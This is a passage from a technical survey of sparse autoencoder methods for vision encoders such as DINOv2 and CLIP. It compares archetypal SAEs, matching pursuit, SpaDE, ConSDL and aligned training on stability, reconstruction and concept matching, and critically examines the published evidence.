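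Because centroids are averages, they miss the extremes of the data. The relaxed version therefore lets each atom move a short distance outside the hull:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \|\Lambda_i\|_2 \le \delta.$$

Here $\Lambda_i$ is the shift of atom $i$, and $\delta$ is its maximum length. The paper's equation limits the squared length of $\Lambda$ as a whole, but the published code limits the length of each row. The experiments use $\delta$ up to 1. If every coordinate has a variance of 1, a typical DINOv2 activation has a length of about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$, so even the largest shift is small by comparison. In the Overcomplete library, the user supplies both $\delta$ and the points, which can be centroids or sampled activations, as the Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)* shows.

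The code initializes $W$ to the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ to zero, so each atom starts exactly at the centroid with the same index.

### What the constraint rules out

The atoms of an ordinary SAE can point in any direction, including ones unlike any real activation. Editing an activation along such an atom may have no meaningful effect in the encoder. In the example with three points, every activation has an angle between 14° and 76°, and so does every weighted average of them. An ordinary SAE could learn an atom along (1, −1), at −45°, but an archetypal SAE could not.

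Subtracting the average activation first changes which atoms are allowed. In the example, the average is (2, 2), and subtracting it moves the points to (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1). Two thirds of the first plus one third of the last is (1, −1), so the atom that was forbidden is now allowed. The same happens in higher dimensions if the data vary in every direction. The hull of the centred data then surrounds the origin, so it includes a short vector in every direction, and the SAE can make up for a short atom with a larger activation.

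Fel and colleagues write that they standardised each coordinate, which includes subtracting its average. If so, their constraint limited the length of atoms but ruled out no direction, which weakens the simple explanation that the atoms are stable because they cannot leave the region of the data. The constraint could still have influenced training, because atoms in directions with little data have to be short and need unusually large activations.

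The paper's formal result on stability is also weak. It considers two datasets $A$ and $A'$ that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and shows that

$$\|D - D'\|_F \le \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{n}\,\min\big(\|A\|_F, \|A'\|_F\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. When the two datasets are identical, $\varepsilon$ is zero but the second term remains. That term grows with the number of tokens and is enormous for a real dataset. Any two dictionaries satisfy the limit if none of their atoms is longer than the longest activation, even if the dictionaries have nothing in common. The theorem therefore doesn't show that runs with different seeds agree, and the case for stability rests on the experiments.

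### The results on DINOv2

The table compares the relaxed archetypal SAE, trained using the TopK rule, with the other methods. The last column is one minus the cosine similarity between each atom and its most similar real activation, averaged over all atoms.

| Method | Explained variance | Stability | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
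| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The archetypal SAE nearly matched TopK's reconstruction and the older methods' stability. About 2% of its latents were dead, while the other SAEs had none.

Fel and colleagues then tested whether the latents separate known objects. They generated twelve sets of synthetic images, such as gems, flowers and playing cards, with 9 to 20 different objects per set, and made collages of four objects each. The dictionary had exactly as many latents as the set had objects, and the SAE received one pooled activation per collage. For each object, they looked for the latent and threshold that best predicted whether the object was present. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.945 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.814 for TopK.

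The scores understate the gap, because a classifier that always answered "absent" would score 0.8 in a set of 20 objects. The archetypal SAE made about 70% fewer errors than TopK, and results on three other encoders were similar. But these dictionaries had at most 20 latents and were trained on 2,000 images per set, so the test has little in common with training thousands of latents on patch tokens.

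It is also unclear why the constraint would help here. Every collage shows four objects, so if their contributions add up, no average of uncentred collage activations can equal the contribution of a single gem. The score depends only on when latents activate, which the encoder determines, so the archetypal atoms could score well without cleanly representing single objects.

The last benchmark compared atoms with the directions an image classifier uses. For each class, the researchers found the highest cosine similarity between any atom and the classifier's weight vector. They then averaged these values over all classes. DINOv2 has no built-in classifier, so they used three other encoders. The table shows the scores for dictionaries with 32,000 latents.

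| Encoder | TopK | Archetypal, $\delta = 0$ | Archetypal, $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.168 | 0.400 | 0.558 |
| ResNet50 | 0.313 | 0.613 | 0.621 |
| ViT | 0.294 | 0.372 | 0.501 |

The archetypal dictionaries did much better at this size. They did not beat TopK in every setting, since a ConvNeXt dictionary with 512 latents and $\delta = 1$ scored 0.117, below TopK's 0.168. At 32,000 latents, letting atoms leave the hull improved alignment on all three encoders, so restricting atoms to the hull is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. Starting from k-means centroids may have contributed, because a classifier's weight vector for a class tends to point towards that class's average activation, and some centroids are probably close to such averages.

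Some latents in a larger archetypal dictionary of DINOv2, with 16,000 atoms, were very specific. One activated on the shadows of dogs, another along the edges of petals, and another on barbers but not on their customers. For rabbits, the archetypal SAE had separate latents for ears, faces and paws, while the TopK latents separated the body parts less clearly.

### A dictionary of 32,000 atoms

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used the archetypal recipe for a much larger study of DINOv2. They trained on all 261 tokens per image from the base model with four registers. The dictionary had 32,000 atoms built from 128,000 centroids, and BatchTopK kept an average of eight latents per token. After 50 passes over about 1.4 million ImageNet images, the dictionary explained more than 88% of the variance. A full weight matrix for this dictionary would have 4.1 billion entries,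 about 167 times as many as the atoms contain.

Eight latents explain 88% of the variance, which is impressive compared with the earlier dictionary, which used about 200 to explain 89%. The wider dictionary probably helped, and high-norm registers may also have raised the figure.

The researchers trained linear models on DINOv2's activations for three tasks, and ranked latents by multiplying each one's average activation by the alignment of its atom with each model's weights. For classification, the top latents for many classes included one that activated everywhere except on the object. For example, a "rabbit elsewhere" latent activates on the grass around a rabbit, but only when the rabbit is in the image. The researchers checked this by masking random parts of the image thousands of times, and hiding the animal lowered the latent's activation most. A map of this latent would wrongly suggest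 that the classifier relies on the grass.

The other tasks relied on different latents. The top 50 for segmentation all followed object outlines. Those for depth estimation fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows, and changes between sharp and blurred texture. The study also found one latent that activated only on the CLS token and hundreds that activated only on registers. The register latents seemed to represent properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. Three latents were active across the whole dataset and encoded a patch's position in the image.

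*Into the Rabbit Hull* draws conclusions about DINOv2 from the geometry of the atoms. Many atoms formed tight clusters, and they concentrated in fewer directions than random vectors would. According to the abstract, the dictionary starts at random and becomes more clustered during training. But the published code for archetypal SAEs starts the atoms at k-means centroids, which may already be clustered.

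The comparison in *Archetypal SAE* suggests that this geometry depends heavily on the training method. In the archetypal dictionary of DINOv2, a single direction accounted for about 17% of the total squared length of the atoms, compared with 0.7% in the TopK dictionary. Both dictionaries used the same encoder, so a difference this large must come mostly from the training method. Conclusions about how concepts are arranged in DINOv2 would be safer if they also held for a dictionary with free atoms and random initialization.

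*Into the Rabbit Hull* also proposes that a token is a sum of several weighted averages, such as one over kinds of animal, one over colours and one over positions. This fits how attention works, since each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds up their outputs. As evidence, the researchers reconstructed an image's tokens from only ten archetypes about as well as an SAE did. However, the archetypes were specific to that image, which makes the task easier than reconstructing every image from a shared dictionary. The researchers describe their evidence as compatible with the idea, not as proof.

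### Every archetypal run had the same start

Brzozowski and Chung object that the stability comparison changed two things at once. Each TopK run started from different random atoms. The archetypal runs had different encoder weights and saw the data in a different order, but their atoms all started at the same centroids, so their stability was exactly 1 before the first training step.

To separate the effect of initialization from that of the constraint, Brzozowski and Chung trained an ordinary TopK SAE whose atoms also started at the centroids. They used Fel and colleagues' published example notebook, which contains DINOv2 patch activations for a single ImageNet class, rabbits. They repeated the test on Pythia-160m, a small language model, and centred the activations in both cases. Their distance measure is one minus stability, so lower values mean closer agreement.

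| Dictionary | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 explained variance | Pythia distance | Pythia explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

On DINOv2, the shared start alone raised TopK's stability from 0.567 to 0.932, about the level that Fel and colleagues reported for their method. Adding the archetypal constraint reduced both the agreement between runs and the quality of reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung also removed the constraint from the archetypal code and got exactly the same results as TopK with a shared start. This checks the code but adds no evidence, because the two programs then train the same model.

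The test covers only one class of images and one set of hyperparameters, and the dictionaries explain only a little over half of the variance. The archetypal SAE also reached a stability of only 0.757, well below the original 0.927, so the test does not fully reproduce the result in dispute. Still, it provides the comparison that was missing from *Archetypal SAE*, and it clearly shows that a shared initialisation can produce very stable dictionaries without the hull.

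The results fit another part of the critique less well. Brzozowski and Chung describe archetypal stability as initial agreement that training preserves, and argue that the limit $\delta$ keeps two runs within a distance of $2\delta$. This bound holds only if $W$ stays at its initial value, and training can move an atom anywhere in the hull by changing $W$. On DINOv2, the distance between archetypal runs grew from zero to 0.243. On Pythia, the distance stayed at zero throughout a separate, longer experiment, but the table above gives 0.170. The two Pythia experiments used different texts and slightly different measures, but neither difference obviously explains the gap.

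### Starting from different points

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability from stabilisation. Two runs are stable if they agree at the end of training, and they stabilise if they start out different and become more similar. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data lead different runs to the same atoms. Fixing every source of randomness would give any method a stability of 1, but that would not be evidence about the encoder.

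To test for stabilisation, they trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on Pythia for 50 million tokens, this time with random starts for both methods. The archetypal runs began at a nearest-neighbour distance of about 0.88 and ended at about 0.35, while the TopK runs ended at about 0.17. The archetypal constraint therefore seemed to slow convergence.

The random start may have put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage, though. The initial weights in $W$ were random, and if such weights are spread over thousands of centred centroids, the weighted average of the centroids is close to zero. Many atoms may therefore have started as very short vectors with little connection to any cluster. Both methods also used the same learning rate, although changing a weight in $W$ moves an atom differently from changing the atom directly. Brzozowski and Chung did not try other settings.

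Classical archetypal analysis also depends on good initialisation. *Archetypal Analysis++* (Mair and Sjölund, 2023) notes that common initialisation methods tend to lead to poor solutions, and proposes choosing the starting points one by one according to their influence on the error. It is therefore not very surprising that an archetypal SAE does badly from random weights. The constraint did not make the dictionaries from different runs more similar in this experiment, but a better random start might narrow the gap with TopK.

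No image experiment compares archetypal runs that start from different atoms either. The DINOv2 test compares shared and random starts, but only for TopK.

### Cosines on uncentred data

The other objection is to the measure itself, cosine similarity, which compares directions from the origin. If all activations share a large average, every centroid contains that average and points in roughly the same direction. Two unrelated atoms near the data then look similar.

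Brzozowski and Chung measured this effect in the DINOv2 centroids and found that the average cosine similarity between two centroids was 0.298 before centring and −0.001 after it. *Archetypal SAE* states that the activations were standardised, which would have removed the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no centring in the example notebook or in the Overcomplete library. They conclude that the published stability scores are inflated. Their evidence covers only the public code, and Fel and colleagues may have used other code to prepare the data for the paper.

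Even if the activations were not centred, the effect on the headline number is probably modest. Suppose that the shared average makes up a share $r$ of each atom's squared length, and that two matched atoms have a cosine similarity of $c$ once the average is removed. Their similarity before centring is then

$$r + (1 - r)\,c.$$

Unrelated atoms have $c = 0$, so the measurement above gives $r \approx 0.298$. A stability of 0.927 before centring would then correspond to a $c$ of about 0.90, still far above the 0.542 of TopK. This estimate is rough because trained atoms may share more or less of the average than the centroids do. It suggests that the common start matters much more than the choice of measure. Brzozowski and Chung also say that their main conclusion does not depend on the cosine problem.

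Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either objection.

### What the critique leaves standing

Brzozowski and Chung's critique supports the original finding that ordinary SAEs are unstable. With random starts, their TopK dictionaries had a stability of 0.567 on DINOv2, close to the 0.542 in *Archetypal SAE*. They also do not dispute that archetypal atoms resemble real activations, which can make the atoms easier to interpret. The evidence for the latents in *Into the Rabbit Hull* does not depend on the stability claim, because the researchers tested some of them directly by changing the image. It is unknown how many of the 32,000 latents would reappear in a dictionary trained from a different start.

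The improved scores on collages and classifier directions also remain valid, but their cause is uncertain. Both benchmarks compared archetypal SAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs, so the improvement could again come from initializing the dictionary with k-means centroids. Running both benchmarks on TopK SAEs initialized the same way would settle this, but neither group has reported doing so.

Starting every run at the same centroids is still a legitimate way to make dictionaries easier to use. If a team retrains its SAE after adding images or changing the learning rate, a shared start should keep most latents recognisable, so the team can keep its existing labels and see which latents changed. On the rabbit images, the shared start reduced TopK's explained variance by only 0.3 percentage points. For users who mainly want repeatable results, this evidence supports starting an ordinary TopK dictionary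 at the centroids and leaving out the hull constraint. Brzozowski and Chung also propose tying each latent's encoder row to its atom, and report that this improves stability across seeds.

Stability that comes from a shared start is not evidence that the latents are real features of the encoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds next to reconstruction error, but the stability score is useful only if the report also describes how the runs were initialized. Brzozowski and Chung used a single set of centroids for all archetypal dictionaries, even in their random-start runs. A stricter test would split the images in half, run k-means separately on each half, and train one dictionary from each set of centroids. If those dictionaries still agreed, the centroids would reflect structure shared by different images, and the k-means start would be more than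 a convenient way to fix the result.

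## Matching pursuit, distance-based and sparse-coding dictionaries

Archetypal SAEs restrict the atoms but keep the usual encoder. Other researchers trace several problems of SAEs to that encoder. Its single matrix multiplication takes very little computation but limits which concepts each latent can pick out.

### The assumption inside each sparsity rule

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active wherever its encoder score exceeds a fixed threshold, which means everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction from the origin, at distances of 1, 3 and 5. A latent can be active on only the nearest or only the farthest, but if it is active on the middle one, it is also active on at least one of the others.

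TopK instead keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores. If the encoder has no biases, doubling an activation doubles every score, so TopK selects the same latents. It would then separate concepts by angle but not by length, and all three concepts would activate the same latents.

Hindupur and colleagues put these limits into one framework. In their account, the encoder computes a list of scores $v$ and then replaces it with the nearest point in some set $\mathcal{S}$:

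$$\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} \|\pi - v\|_2^2 .$$

This operation is called a projection, and the choice of $\mathcal{S}$ determines the sparsity rule. For ReLU, the set contains every vector without negative entries, so the scores (3, 1, −2) become (3, 1, 0). For TopK, the vectors must also have at most $k$ non-zero entries, so with $k = 1$ the same scores become (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU is instead the sum of two projections, a ReLU and a step function.

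| Rule | A latent is active on | Concepts it suits | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | one side of a flat boundary | those a flat cut can separate | varies |
| TopK | a range of directions | those at different angles, all equally complex | always $k$ |
| SpaDE | a region around a point | those at a distance from each other | varies |

Hindupur and colleagues tested the first two rows on artificial clusters. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an easily separated cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1. For a cluster that no flat cut could isolate, their scores never exceeded 0.5. (F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that belong to the cluster with the share of the cluster that it covers.)

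Another test used five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. BatchTopK was not tested, but this problem should affect it less because its number of active latents varies between tokens.

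### SpaDE, an encoder based on distance

The third row of the table is the alternative that Hindupur and colleagues propose, the sparsemax distance encoder (SpaDE). Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, a point in the space of activations, and its score depends on the squared distance to that point:

$$z = \text{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\, d(x)\big), \qquad d_i(x) = \|x - w_i\|_2^2 .$$

Sparsemax projects a vector of scores onto the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. It subtracts the same number $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing $\tau$ so that the remaining entries sum to 1.

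Suppose three prototypes lie at 1, 3 and 5 on a line. An activation at 3.2 has squared distances of 4.84, 0.04 and 3.24 from them. If $\lambda = 1$, the latent activations are (0, 1, 0), so only the middle concept's latent is active. If $\lambda = 0.1$, they are (0.12, 0.60, 0.28), so a larger $\lambda$ makes the code sparser.

Expanding the square shows how this differs from an ordinary encoder. The term $\|x\|_2^2$ is the same for every latent, and sparsemax gives the same result if all scores shift equally. What remains is

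$$z_i = \max\big(0,\; 2\lambda\, w_i \cdot x - \lambda \|w_i\|_2^2 - \tau(x)\big).$$

This is a linear encoder with a ReLU, except that the threshold $\tau(x)$ changes with the input. The bias $-\lambda\|w_i\|_2^2$ makes the length of $w_i$ matter, and the changing threshold lets a latent be active on the middle concept alone.

Because the activations sum to 1, the decoder returns a weighted average of atoms plus a fixed bias. A feature twice as strong cannot simply have twice the activation, so the dictionary may need several atoms for different strengths. It may also need separate atoms for combinations of features, such as a patch that is feathery, blurred and near the left edge. Hindupur and colleagues studied only mutually exclusive concepts, and expect latents to co-occur differently when concepts overlap.

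Their vision test used Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes and about 1,500 images per class. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 200 latents, on all 261 tokens per image from the base DINOv2 with registers. Fifty passes over the images gave about 200 million tokens.

SpaDE had the highest-F1 latent for every class, with perfect scores for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. Its latents also co-occurred across classes less than those of the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries. Other latents matched parts of objects, such as fins, snouts and church windows.

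This is a favourable setting for SpaDE, since each Imagenette image has one label and the classes are far apart. The dictionary is also narrower than the activation (200 latents for 768 dimensions), unlike almost every other dictionary described so far. A test with thousands of latents and overlapping concepts would show whether the advantage holds.

### Matching pursuit

A matching pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time. Mallat and Zhang published the matching pursuit algorithm in 1993, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), by Valérie Costa and colleagues, turns it into an SAE encoder. The residual $r$ is the part of the activation not yet explained, and it starts at $x - b_{\text{pre}}$. Each step then

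1. computes the inner product of $r$ with every atom;
2. chooses the atom $d_j$ with the largest one;
3. adds that inner product to the activation of latent $j$;
4. subtracts the atom's contribution, so $r$ becomes $r - (d_j \cdot r)\,d_j$.

There is no separate encoder matrix, which halves the number of weights. Suppose a dictionary has the atoms "dog" (1, 0, 0), "poodle" (0, 1, 0) and "spaniel" (0, 0.8, 0.6). The two breed atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and both are at right angles to "dog". A photograph of a poodle has the activation (1, 3, 0), which is one part "dog" and three parts "poodle".

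| Step | Dog | Poodle | Spaniel | Chosen | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 | poodle, at 3 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | dog, at 1 | (0, 0, 0) |

A TopK encoder with $k = 2$ whose rows are these same atoms would select "poodle" and "spaniel", because it never updates the scores. It would miss "dog" and activate a second breed that isn't in the input. A trained encoder can use other rows. With three atoms in three dimensions, it could undo the overlap exactly, but with thousands of atoms in 768 dimensions, no single matrix can do this for every combination of atoms.

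The example has what *From Flat to Hierarchical* calls conditional orthogonality, where atoms at different levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal but atoms at the same level may overlap. Matching pursuit suits this structure because each new residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen. The squared error also falls by $(d_j \cdot r)^2$ at each step, so extra steps never make the reconstruction worse.

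But matching pursuit is greedy and can make early mistakes that it never corrects. If a photograph shows a poodle and a spaniel equally, its activation is (0, 1.8, 0.6). Matching pursuit gives the breed it picks first an activation of 1.8 and the other only 0.36, after which no atom improves the result. Orthogonal matching pursuit, an older variant, refits all the chosen activations after each step and gives both breeds an activation of 1.

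*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests recovery on an artificial tree of 20 concepts, in which 3 of 11 parents have three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries mixed the parents into the atoms of their children. A nested (Matryoshka) loss prevented this but pushed siblings apart, giving them negative similarities absent from the data. Matching pursuit recovered both parent-child and sibling relations when siblings overlapped moderately, but did worse when they overlapped strongly. The data had the structure that matching pursuit is designed for, so the result does not show that image encoders have it.

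### Matching pursuit on vision encoders

The vision experiments used the final layers of SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a vision transformer trained on labels. Each dictionary had an expansion factor of 25 and was trained for 50 passes over ImageNet. The paper reports about 25 billion tokens for DINOv2, though 50 passes at 261 tokens per image come to 16.7 billion. The matching pursuit SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at similar sparsity on all four encoders.

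*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such advantage on CLIP ViT-B/16. At an expansion factor of 16, matching pursuit and TopK both explained 94% of the variance with 32 latents and 95% with 64. With 128, matching pursuit explained 97% and TopK 96%. Choi and colleagues trained for one pass instead of 50 and used fewer matching pursuit steps in training than in most tests. Either choice may have reduced matching pursuit's lead.

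Being able to choose L0 after training is a clearer benefit. On DINOv2, matching pursuit's error fell steadily with more steps, while TopK dictionaries could overfit to the $k$ used in training.

Atoms in matching pursuit dictionaries are more similar to one another than atoms in ordinary dictionaries, yet the atoms chosen for any one input overlap less. *From Flat to Hierarchical* treats this as a sign of conditional orthogonality. Duplication is a simpler explanation for part of it. Choi and colleagues counted an average of 2,623 near-duplicates among the 12,288 atoms of the widest CLIP dictionaries. Once the algorithm has subtracted the contribution of one of two near-identical atoms, little of what remains matches the other, so the two rarely appear together.

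Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used matching pursuit to train dictionaries of 1,000 atoms directly on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. With ten steps per image, the first atoms chosen tended to look like whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes. The algorithm selects the largest contribution first, so some ordering by size is inevitable, but it doesn't require the large contributions to be whole digits.

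Costa's group also trained SAEs on CLIP embeddings of photographs and their captions. Standard SAEs mostly learned latents for only images or only text, while matching-pursuit SAEs learned many that activated on both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that the early steps remove what is specific to images or text and leave the shared content. If so, subtracting the average image embedding from images and the average text embedding from captions might help a standard SAE in the same way, because CLIP keeps the two kinds of embedding in separate regions. This would be a useful control.

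### The cost at inference

Each step compares the residual with the whole dictionary, so the running time grows with L0. Choi and colleagues measured it on an H100 GPU, excluding the time to run CLIP.

| Expansion factor and L0 | TopK | Matching pursuit | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, with L0 of 32 | 0.10 µs | 1.88 µs | 2.03 µs |
| 8, with L0 of 64 | 0.18 µs | 7.22 µs | 4.00 µs |
| 16, with L0 of 128 | 0.35 µs | 29.01 µs | 8.04 µs |

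These are times per token. At the rates in the last row, one pass over ImageNet (252 million tokens) would take about a minute and a half for TopK and two hours for matching pursuit.

Much of this cost is avoidable. When the algorithm subtracts $c\,d_j$, the new scores are

$$W_{\text{dec}}^\top (r - c\,d_j) = W_{\text{dec}}^\top r - c\, W_{\text{dec}}^\top d_j ,$$

so a program that has stored the inner products between all atoms needs only one column of that table per step. For 12,288 atoms, the table takes about 600 megabytes at four bytes per number. The operation counts that Choi and colleagues report suggest that their program instead performed two full matrix multiplications at every step.

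### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

The last column of the table refers to consistent sparse dictionary learning (ConSDL), which Choi and colleagues proposed in October 2026. They suspect that different runs find different dictionaries partly because the encoder estimates the latent activations poorly, and training then adjusts the atoms to fit those estimates. ConSDL has no encoder. For each token, it solves

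$$\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - b_{\text{pre}} - W_{\text{dec}}\,z\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

This is classical sparse coding. The solver, FISTA, starts with all activations at zero and improves them together over 30 iterations. Each update accounts for what the other latents already reconstruct. ConSDL then keeps the active latents and refits their activations without the L1 penalty, which removes the shrinkage it causes. For the photograph with both dogs, a moderate $\lambda$ would select both breeds, and refitting would give each an activation of 1.

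Training then updates the atoms while holding the activations fixed. An extra loss term penalises pairs of very similar atoms that are active on the same token, because otherwise many atoms become near-copies.

Results on artificial data with known atoms partly support the idea. Choi and colleagues froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and recomputed the activations with FISTA. For TopK with 3,072 atoms, the correlation with the true activations rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 atoms, TopK had not learned the right dictionary, and the correlation stayed at 0.02. Better activations therefore help little once an SAE has learned the wrong dictionary, which is why ConSDL uses them throughout training.

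### Agreement and dictionary use on CLIP and DINOv2

Choi and colleagues trained ConSDL and six kinds of SAE on the second-to-last layers of CLIP ViT-B/16 and the base DINOv2 without registers. They used all patch and CLS tokens from one pass over ImageNet. The dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 latents and a target L0 of 32, 64 or 128. They ran each combination with three seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. Unlike the archetypal runs, these runs did not share a starting dictionary.

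They measured the stability of the atoms as in the archetypal work, and also how well the activations of matched latents correlate across tokens. A latent counts as usable if it is neither dead nor a near-duplicate. The table shows the widest CLIP dictionaries. iSAE is a TopK variant designed for consistency, and its latents can be negative.

| Method | Atoms, L0 32 | Atoms, L0 64 | Atoms, L0 128 | Activations, L0 128 | Usable, L0 128 | FVU, L0 128 |
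|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 99% | 0.07 |
| TopK | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.04 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 at L0 64 and 128; 0.42 at 32 | | | 0.44 | 100% | 0.04 |
| Matryoshka | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 79% | 0.03 |
| iSAE | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 100% | 0.04 |
| ConSDL | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 100% | 0.08 |

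ConSDL's clearest advantage is in how well its activations agree between runs. Averaged over all nine combinations of width and L0, the correlation between runs was 0.73 on CLIP and 0.78 on DINOv2, compared with 0.63 and 0.69 for TopK. Atom agreement averaged 0.78 and 0.84 for ConSDL, compared with 0.67 and 0.73 for TopK, but ConSDL led the next-best method by only 4.8% on CLIP and 1.6% on DINOv2. In the widest CLIP dictionaries, matching pursuit and iSAE both had slightly better atom agreement than ConSDL at L0 values of 32 and 64.

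ConSDL was more consistent but reconstructed less accurately. At an L0 of about 128, it left 8% of the variance unexplained, twice as much as TopK. Choi and colleagues describe reconstruction as similar across methods, which is true of explained variance (92% and 96%) but not of the error. They chose the settings for ConSDL and the ReLU SAE by the product of atom agreement and the usable share, which gave these two methods an advantage on the scores in the table. In a separate sweep on a small CLIP dictionary, several ConSDL settings beat the best competing method, so the result does not depend on a single choice of settings.

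Near-duplicate atoms can raise the atom scores. Dropping ConSDL's penalty on similar atoms raised its agreement from 0.78 to 0.85 on the widest CLIP dictionary at an L0 of about 128, but left only 55% of its latents usable. Removing the most similar atoms brought the score back down to 0.78. Duplicates may therefore also raise the score of matching pursuit, where about a fifth of the atoms are near-copies.

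Runs can also agree with each other without recovering the true atoms. On artificial data with about 9,000 atoms that occurred at very uneven frequencies, matching pursuit runs had an agreement of 0.61 with each other but only 0.19 with the true atoms, close to the score for unrelated directions. ConSDL scored above 0.9 on both. Those data were sparse sums of random directions, as sparse coding assumes, and ConSDL's lower agreement on real encoders suggests that their activations fit this assumption less well. On GPT-2, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that latents missing from other runs still lay in subspaces that reappeared, so some disagreement may come from different choices of axes within the same subspace.

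Choi and colleagues also tried archetypal SAEs, but left them out of the comparison because the results were too unstable. The two approaches have therefore not been compared directly on image encoders. At the largest width, ConSDL takes about ten times as long to train as TopK, but one pass over ImageNet would still take only about 37 minutes on an H100, not counting the time to run CLIP.

### Aligned training

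Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, keep the fast encoder and add one constraint. If $w_i$ is a latent's encoder row and $d_i$ its atom, they require

$$w_i \cdot d_i = 1 .$$

If an activation is exactly $a\,d_i$ and the biases are zero, the encoder gives latent $i$ a value of $a\,(w_i \cdot d_i)$, which is correct only if $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. In existing language-model SAEs, Brzozowski and Chung found two groups of latents, one with inner products near 1 and the other with inner products near 0. Latents in the first group were more likely to reappear in another dictionary and somewhat easier for a language model to describe.

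To enforce the constraint, the program trains a free vector $u_i$ and computes the encoder row from it:

$$w_i = u_i + \frac{1 - u_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|_2^2}\, d_i .$$

For the atom (1, 0) and the free vector (0.3, 0.5), the encoder row is (1, 0.5). The component along the atom is fixed, but training can still adjust the perpendicular component to cancel interference from other atoms. This constraint is looser than setting the encoder row equal to the atom, which reduced dead latents in their tests but worsened reconstruction.

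The experiments used the language models Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. At the smallest size, about 20% of the latents in ordinary ReLU dictionaries were dead. Aligned training reduced this to almost zero without resampling or an auxiliary loss, and generally improved reconstruction. Atoms from different seeds also agreed more closely, and this difference appeared early in training.

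Brzozowski and Chung report no tests of aligned training on vision encoders, but trying it would require little change to the usual recipe. An encoder that starts as the transpose of a decoder with unit-length atoms already satisfies the constraint, so aligned training only has to maintain it. Anyone with the weights of a published image dictionary can also compute the inner products, without running any images, to check whether the same two groups of latents appear.

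## Tests of training recipes against annotated concepts

Researchers can measure reconstruction error, L0, dead latents and agreement between runs without knowing what any latent means. To test whether a recipe that does well on these measures also produces latents that people can understand, they need an outside reference, such as human labels on photographs.

### Matching latents to bird attributes and objects

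Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used two labelled image collections. CUB has photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 312 attributes such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill. COCO has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on each collection, using final-layer CLS tokens from CLIP ViT-L/14 and the small DINOv2. Every variant except JumpReLU had an L0 of 32, matching the average number of attributes per CUB photograph.

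The dictionaries had 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 latents. CLIP's token activations have 1,024 dimensions at this layer, so only the two largest dictionaries are wider than the activation. The largest has an expansion factor of 4, while most dictionaries in earlier sections had factors of 8 to 64.

The matching method treats each latent as simply on or off for each image. It compares the images where the latent is on with the images that have the attribute, using the score

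$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

Here $P$ is the share of images where the latent is on that have the attribute, and $R$ is the share of images with the attribute where the latent is on. A $\beta$ below 1 gives more weight to $P$. Suppose there are ten photographs, and the birds in photographs 1 to 6 have striped breasts.

| Latent | On for photographs | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
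| A | 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 4–7 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| C | 1–10 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

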